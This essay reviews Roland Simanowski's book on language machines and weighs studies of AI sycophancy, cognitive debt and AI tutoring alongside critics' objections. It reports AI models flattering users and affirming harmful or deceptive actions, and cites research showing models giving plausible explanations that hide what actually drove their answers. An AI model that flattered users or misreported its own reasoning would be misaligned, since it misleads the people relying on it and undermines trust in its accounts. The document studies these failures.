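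Most chatbots aren't meant to change anyone's mind, though, and the more everyday problem is that they agree too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. A 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues examined 11 leading models. They affirmed what users had done roughly 50 percent more often than people did, even where deception or harm was involved, according to QOSHE's *AI Doesn't Flatter You* (2026). The study's title states the consequences: *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

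Sycophancy comes partly from the second upbringing, when the model is trained on human ratings. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, this training rewards agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT absurdly flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. The company reversed the worst of the flattery within days, but the incentive remains because people like being agreed with. "Protect me from what I want", which the artist Jenny Holzer put on an electronic sign in Times Square in the 1980s, describes the problem well.

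The mistress and her servant come from Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*, in which a lord has a bondsman work for him and enjoys the results. Only the bondsman works on things directly, so he learns to shape them and recognises himself in his work, while the lord comes to depend on him. A person who can no longer write a difficult letter without a chatbot resembles the lord. But the chatbot is a poor match for the bondsman, because there is little reason to think that a model comes to know itself by drafting letters. If anyone gains from the user's dependence, it is the company, which sells access to the chatbot and can raise the price.

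### Does AI make people think less?

Simanowski was due to speak in Jena on 12 November 2026 about *Allmählichkeitsschäden*, a German insurance term for damage that builds up slowly, such as rot from a dripping pipe. According to the announcement, Friedrich-Schiller-Universität Jena's *Abendvortrag "Der neue Teufelspakt mit der KI und seine Allmählichkeitsschäden"*, he would discuss a "fourfold loss of sovereignty" and why people must protect themselves above all from themselves. The announcement does not name the four losses.

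Slow damage is hard to demonstrate, but Simanowski opens his January 2026 essay by stating that first studies show AI is making people stupider. The more they use it, he writes, the lower their cognitive activity and eventually their capacity for critical thinking. He names no study in the essay, but he later puts "cognitive debt" in quotation marks, a phrase that comes from an experiment at the MIT Media Lab.

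In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays in three sessions while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, meaning the least coordinated activity between brain regions. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. For a fourth session, 18 people came back and swapped conditions. Those who switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided still showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands.

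Low activity during the first three sessions proves little, just as taking the lift doesn't tell us whether someone can still climb stairs. Only the fourth session tests whether people lost an ability, and it had 18 participants split between two directions of switching. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the design needed about 159 participants for a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, a stricter standard than the customary 80 percent. They also point out that the ChatGPT group had stronger connectivity than the search group in some bands, and that reciting one sentence is a poor measure of learning.

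Stanković and colleagues doubt that cognitive debt simply grows with the amount of help, because the search-engine group quoted their essays about as well as those who had written without any tool. But this result helps Simanowski's case. One would expect it from the story of the librarian, in which readers still have to do the work when they follow links, but not when they get a direct answer. The groups are too small for this to be more than suggestive.

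*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) describes a possible mechanism, a "cognitive debt cycle" in which students delegate work because they trust the AI, get worse at doing it alone and therefore delegate more. Its survey covered 299 science and technology students, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). The survey can't establish that the cycle happens, because weaker students may delegate more to begin with.

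Grades are also a poor guide to learning when students can use AI for the graded work. In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026), Hausman and colleagues examined records of about 36,000 students at an Israeli university. They estimated that AI raised grades by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses that relied on take-home work. Those students handed in slightly better work, but they may have learned more or less than before.

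*PAUSE* also summarises the best evidence for slow damage, which comes from ten years of records from an adaptive tutoring program, covering 3.2 million interactions. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions about what they had retained. People who skipped the practice lost particular knowledge, which is a much smaller claim than that they became "stupider".

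Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested whether the loss is avoidable in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, with a version told to give hints and withhold the answer, or without AI. Both AI groups did better than the third group during practice. In the exam, which everyone took without AI, the ordinary-chat group scored 17 percent lower than the students who had practised without AI, while the hint group scored about the same as them.

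An AI tutor can improve results when teachers are in charge. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms, chosen at random, used a Gemini tutor in about half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the goals, had pupils work with the tutor in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. These classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49, and Google was evaluating its own product, although an outside firm wrote and ran the tests.

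This tutor was nearly the opposite of the obstructing librarian. It asked guiding questions in 76 percent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2 percent. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, adds that the share of questions in which pupils asked for a solution fell from 25 percent in the first week to 10 percent in the last. But pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. The trial's estimated gain was about 0.45 for a pupil one standard deviation above the average and about 0.06 for a pupil one standard deviation below it.

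*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also reports a gain for university students, of 0.32 standard deviations on exams that they mostly sat on paper under supervision. In both trials teachers shaped how students used the AI, so the gains are weak evidence about students who use an ordinary chatbot alone. Those students are closer to Simanowski's case and to the Turkish pupils who did worse. The trials do show that using a chatbot to learn doesn't have to make people learn less, but an eight-week trial can't rule out the gradual harm that Simanowski compares to a dripping pipe.

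### Asking twice

Simanowski's remedy is philosophical media literacy. He distinguishes the ability to use a medium from the ability to reflect on it, which means asking what the medium does to people and what they can do about any effects they dislike. He thinks schools have tended to teach one or the other. Nobody had to learn how to watch television, so teachers could concentrate on manipulation and the entertainment industry. The internet was harder to use, and computer scientists called for programming lessons. Today's equivalent is "prompt literacy", the skill of asking a chatbot good questions. Simanowski doesn't object to teaching it, as long as students also learn to reflect on the medium.

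His method is to "ask twice" (p. 266). Pupils first ask the machine about a subject, then ask both the machine and themselves why it answered as it did and what changes when they vary the prompt. For example, "Is gun ownership a human right?" encourages a sycophantic model to agree, so pupils compare that question with a neutral one about how gun ownership and human rights are related. They also ask for presents for a girl and for a boy, and discuss why one gets a cosmetics kit and the other an experiment set. In art lessons, they have an AI describe a famous painting, feed the description to an image generator and compare the result with the original. Filk singles out the exercise of asking several models the same question about euthanasia or abortion, where differences in their second upbringing show most clearly. Pupils can also run one model at different temperatures, which Simanowski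 labels from "low" to "feverish and excited".

These are good lessons, and most of them need little preparation. The one on temperature needs some, because ordinary chat apps don't offer the setting. The weak part is asking the machine why it answered as it did. When Simanowski tried this with the presents, the model apologised at once for the stereotype and offered gender-neutral ideas. A sycophantic model would do that whatever had caused its first answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that models can give plausible reasons for an answer while leaving out what influenced it. Pupils could learn a lot from seeing this happen, but they shouldn't take the reply as an explanation of the first answer.

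Varying the prompt is sounder because it is an experiment, but it needs repetition. If a model gives one of two answers 70 percent of the time, two pupils who type the same question will get different answers in 42 percent of cases. A class that tries each wording once may attribute a chance difference to the wording. Thirty pupils can easily try each wording thirty times and count the answers, which would also teach them more about probability in language than a definition would.

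Simanowski wants all this to happen in ordinary classrooms, with teachers who are curious rather than afraid. He rejects banning the chatbot, but also using it merely as a helpful co-author, which he thinks would add to its authority. He also rejects the expensive low-tech private schools that promise to preserve thinking by excluding the machines. Experience alone doesn't seem to be enough, since *Thinking Less, Trusting More* found that responsible use did not automatically follow from seniority or earlier use of AI.

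Reflection may not be enough. Simanowski himself asks who could resist an app that can digest five papers in an hour. A pupil who can explain sycophancy may still have a chatbot write the essay. A tutor that withholds the answer, or an exam on paper, deals with that temptation more directly, and neither requires philosophical reflection from the pupil.

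## How did critics receive the book, and how strong are their objections?

*Sprachmaschinen* found readers quickly. The BDK listed a fifth edition in its notice of 12 January 2026, about three months after publication, although the bookseller jpc gives 13 February as that edition's release date. A German *Auflage* is often just another print run, and the fifth has the same 288 pages as the first, which suggests demand rather than revision. Print runs vary a lot in size, so the number of editions doesn't show how many copies were sold.

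On 12 June 2026 Simanowski joined *The long night of artificial intelligence*, a three-hour panel at the Cologne philosophy festival phil.COLOGNE. *At phil.COLOGNE 2026* (Mühlhoff, 2026) lists the philosopher Markus Gabriel and the science journalist Sibylle Anderl among the other guests. The newspaper report by Bos (2026), *„Kant war ein Schwachkopf“* ("Kant was an imbecile"), led with Gabriel, who wants to leave moral questions to AI. His position is nearly the opposite of Simanowski's third chapter, which treats the machine's morals as the problem. KOBV-Zentrale (2026), the head office of the Berlin-Brandenburg library network, announced a reading at Berlin's Amerika-Gedenkbibliothek for 1 September. Friedrich-Schiller-Universität Jena calls the book "much noticed" in the announcement of his November lecture, but he teaches there, according to jpc's author note.

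Few reviews are freely accessible. The main ones are a long review by the media scholar Christian Filk in the Austrian journal Medienimpulse and a short notice by the BDK. Two reviews aren't enough to show what critics in general think.

The detectives' association BDK finds "certain redundancies" in the book. This criticism is plausible, since Simanowski's January 2026 essay uses the proverb about the hammer and the nails twice within three pages, both times to conclude that people will automate whatever they can. The BDK still recommends the book to investigators because it helps them see how AI makes knowledge plausible, distorts it and so influences their judgement. It may have in mind a detective who has a model summarise twenty witness statements and gets a smooth account that leaves out an awkward but important detail.

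Filk likes the book more than his list of objections suggests. He finds it a welcome change from the usual AI advice literature, admires Simanowski's talent for coining terms, and calls the classroom exercises concrete and feasible. He considers it required reading for media scholars and an important book "not despite but because of" its one-sidedness, since it forces readers to take a position. This praise is generous, but it holds the book to a lower standard, because a book can be a valuable provocation without being right, and most of Filk's objections are about whether this one is right.

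### Wine with friends

On page 53 Simanowski contrasts human speakers with an AI that "never loved and never drank wine with friends". Filk questions whether words get their meaning from bodily experience. Theorists such as Jacques Derrida and Judith Butler would deny it. They hold that a word has meaning because people have used it before and can use it again in new situations, and because it differs from the other words they might have chosen. A will, for example, keeps its meaning after its writer dies. People who have been blind from birth also use colour words competently, which counts against Simanowski's view.

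Filk adds a posthumanist version of the objection. He argues that the experiencing human subject is itself a historical idea, and that Simanowski's insistence on it may be a "cultural gesture of defence". He cites Katherine Hayles, who described how cybernetics had called this idea of the subject into question long before ChatGPT. But Hayles is awkward support for his objection, because she wrote *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) partly to protest against the idea that information can exist without a body.

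Leif Weatherby takes the case against lived experience much further in *Language Machines* (2025), which is unrelated to Simanowski's book despite the nearly identical title. As Kirschenbaum (2025) explains in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, Weatherby regards a speaker's intention to communicate as a secondary property of language. Kirschenbaum illustrates this by opening a paragraph with an obscenity, which affects readers before they wonder what he meant by it, and later asking whether they were really just trying to grasp his intent.

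Weatherby's argument starts from Ferdinand de Saussure, the Swiss linguist who held that a sign gets its value from its differences from other signs. Most language models use the transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017, which also works with relations, in this case between tokens. Weatherby thinks this is more than a resemblance, because language and computation share certain processes, which language models visibly carry out for the first time. He concludes that the models produce meaning without a human speaker. He calls the opposing attitude "remainder humanism", because it reserves part of language for humans. Simanowski's wine with friends seems to be a good example.

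But Weatherby also describes language models as maps of a culture and as latent "ideologies", which is close to Simanowski's claim that they export a worldview. Simanowski could therefore keep his thesis about culture without the claim about lived experience. He may even have to drop that claim, because if a machine's sentences meant nothing, it would be hard to explain how GPT-3's summary of the Australian gun law could contain an American attitude to guns.

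The literary scholar Hannes Bajohr takes a position somewhere in between. In 2022 he attributed "dumb meaning" to language models, and in *Probabilistische Intuition* he extends the idea to "dumb interpretation", which can make very good sense without being a sign of intelligence. He also reports hearing more than one formerly convinced deconstructionist say that they would never want to read a novel that no human had written. Presumably they would miss having a human author, even if the sentences were meaningful.

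That is a better place for Simanowski to draw the line, and he draws it there in the January essay. He writes that automated replies to hate comments move the poisoning of communication from the content to the interaction. The replies may be excellent, but they remove a contest between citizens and trolls that, in his words, represents a social relationship. Similarly, a chatbot and a friend can apologize in identical words, but only the friend has admitted something and can be reminded of it next year. So Filk is right about page 53, but the argument about counterfeit money doesn't depend on that passage. It even requires the forged replies to be meaningful, because nobody would accept them otherwise.

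In a related objection, Filk asks whether human truth is any less constructed than the machine's, since Bruno Latour and Donna Haraway have argued that scientific facts also come out of networks, practices and relations of power. He expects Simanowski to reply that people can question their own premises and machines can't, but he finds the autonomy this assumes philosophically controversial. A simpler reply is that, on Latour's own account, a claim becomes a fact by surviving rivals' attempts to refute it. A phrase becomes frequent when many people repeat it, which is also a social process but doesn't involve such a test.

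### If the machine was inevitable, why criticise it?

Filk considers his objection to the progress trap the most serious. He asks what the point of criticism is if the spirit of technology realises itself through people. Simanowski wants philosophical media literacy to act as a counterforce, yet he describes the development of AI almost as a law of nature. Filk finds that Simanowski leaves this tension unresolved.

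Criticism is pointless only if "inevitable" is meant in the fatalist sense, that the outcome will arrive whatever people do. Determinism holds that everything has causes, which may include people's arguments, so criticism can still make a difference. The cunning of technology that Simanowski adapts from Hegel sounds a lot like fatalism, since it makes everyone's private purposes serve the same end.

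Simanowski is milder in the January essay, where he writes that the medium rules "without coercion" and that the hammer only seduces people into thinking in its direction. People can see through that kind of influence. He also complains that politicians, schools and the media are acting without a long-term plan, that only the AI companies still have visions, and that there is no public debate on what moral orientation language machines should have in a democracy. If he were a fatalist, he would have no grounds for these complaints. He also jokes that people who share his opinion on media education should write enough to dominate that part of the vector space, and so improve the world through the machine.

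In the same essay, however, he writes that hardly anyone seems willing, and nobody able, to reverse the decisions already made about AI, and that preparing citizens for what is coming is the least one can do. These statements are consistent if he means that AI is here to stay but its effects on users are still open. On that reading, criticism in the classroom makes sense, and Filk's objection to that remedy fails. The objection still holds against the word "inevitable" in the last chapter's subtitle, which the essay supports no better than the book does.

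The book also reminds Filk of what Günther Anders called "Promethean shame", the feeling of falling short of one's own products, and Filk can't tell whether Simanowski shares Anders's pessimism. The end of the essay suggests he doesn't, because there Simanowski recommends arguing about poems and says that what matters is "that we have fun and remain subjects".

### Whom the book leaves out

Filk says that Simanowski hardly mentions accessibility and translation and doesn't ask whether AI can empower marginalised groups, though earlier in the review he acknowledges that the book hints at this. AI can read aloud to blind people, translate for people who don't speak the language, and explain things to people who never had access to an expert. The book probably does discuss translation, since Schweitzer Online lists a section of the introduction called "Pentecost miracle 2.0", and at Pentecost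 the apostles' listeners each heard their own language. But in the January essay, empowerment appears mainly as a company slogan. Simanowski cites the promise of "a new era of personal empowerment" in Mark Zuckerberg's July 2025 manifesto as an example of an empty claim.

This objection is sound, and it is more serious than Filk says. Whether help disempowers people depends on what they could do before. The obstructing librarian keeps a sighted reader from the shelves, but a blind reader couldn't use most of those shelves anyway. An immigrant who has a chatbot write to the tax office hasn't lost the ability to write official German. They may take longer to learn it, which is a real drawback, but it isn't the loss that *Entmündigung* suggests. Simanowski needs cases like these to explain when help becomes harmful, and without them the fourth chapter is mostly about people who could already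 read and write well.

Filk's complaint about missing non-Western perspectives is harder to judge. He points out that Simanowski makes the charge of "cultural imperialism" from a Western standpoint, and asks how people in the Global South see it and whether they have their own models, uses and criticisms. He notes that postcolonial media scholars have found that people rarely adopt a foreign technology without adapting it, which in this case they could do with local models, different training data or subversive prompts.

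Simanowski does pay some attention to the rest of the world. The third chapter has sections called "Africa's gifts" and "Clash of civilisations", the fourth has one with China in its title, and in the librarian passage he names the Chinese chatbot Ernie alongside GPT, Gemini and Claude. He also discusses the advocates of decolonial computing in his essays. But the section headings alone don't show whether the third chapter draws on African critics.

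The point about adaptation matters more than the count of perspectives because it could change the conclusion. An export of values succeeds only if people adopt them. The experiment in which AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western patterns is evidence that people do adopt some of them, at least in a short writing task with an assistant they hadn't chosen. It doesn't show how Indian writers use a chatbot after several years, when they have had time to learn its tendencies and work around them. Simanowski assumes an answer to this when he uses the word "imperialism", and Filk is right to ask for one.

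### Simplified machines and overworked metaphors

According to Filk, Simanowski hardly distinguishes between different models, architectures and training methods. Filk accepts this in a philosophical book but worries that teachers might pass on sweeping judgements. The January essay partly addresses this objection. Simanowski explains tokens, vectors and temperature in the notes, and distinguishes a "numerical" way of educating a model, which uses votes, from a "normative" one, which uses stated principles. He also describes one model that approves of renaming Columbus Day as Indigenous Peoples' Day and another that declines to comment, and suggests that pupils question a chatbot called "Austin-Conservative" alongside a progressive counterpart.

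The essay therefore weakens the objection as it applies to the second upbringing. Filk is too lenient about the second chapter, however. A simplification is harmless in philosophy when the argument doesn't depend on it, but Simanowski's thesis that truth becomes what the majority thinks is a claim about how the machine works. If the machine doesn't simply follow frequency, the philosophy has to change too. Filk repeats without comment that probability is based on frequency, and then discusses what this means for theories of truth.

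He is more critical of metaphors that replace analysis, and cites Hegel's world spirit, the snake that eats its own tail and "Hänschen klein". He counts the obstructing librarian and "incest AI" among the successful metaphors.

A metaphor is useful in an argument if it leads to a claim that could turn out false. The librarian metaphor does, because one can compare what people learn from a direct answer with what they learn from a list of links. The counterfeit money metaphor does too, since it implies that people will start to distrust genuine messages. "Incest AI" leads to a misleading prediction, because inbreeding needs a closed population and developers don't keep their training data closed. Filk has praised one of the images that did worst by this standard.

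The objection is strongest where two of Simanowski's metaphors call for different policies. He opens the January essay with Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who turned against AI and warned in 1991 against putting thirteen-year-olds at the wheel of a Maserati. Simanowski adds that today's AI is at least a Maserati and perhaps a jet. A thirteen-year-old grows up and can learn to drive, so this image suggests waiting, lessons and a licence, whereas the progress trap suggests that the car is steering. Simanowski uses both within a few pages, and a reader carried along by the comparisons may not notice the conflict.

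### A remedy for the privileged?

Simanowski quotes a *New York Times* headline from July 2025, "Thinking Is Becoming a Luxury Good", and fears a division between those who learn to think and those who settle for direct answers. Filk objects that Simanowski's philosophical media literacy also depends on leisure, education and intellectual resources, which people have in unequal amounts, and doubts that it would work in overcrowded classrooms. Filk also finds no systematic answer in the book to how exams should change now that a machine can write any term paper. He mentions oral exams and grading the writing process as possibilities, but says that Simanowski only hints at them.

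This objection fails as a charge of elitism. In the January essay, Simanowski rejects the expensive low-tech schools because they can't be a solution for everyone, and he says teachers don't have to be didactic geniuses to build a lesson out of two prompts. The exercises suit group work, so a class needs only a few devices and access to a chatbot.

It is still unclear who would benefit from the education Simanowski proposes. He wants curious, unafraid teachers, who are harder for schools to get than tablets. He calls the humanities the true habitat of this kind of education and describes a real argument about a poem as "an explosion in the brain", which will appeal most to people who already enjoy poems. In the Sierra Leone trial of an AI tutor, the pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most, and lessons in reflecting on chatbots could easily have the same result. A school could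 check this by testing weak and strong readers separately before and after the course, and could examine Filk's question about overcrowded classrooms in the same trial.
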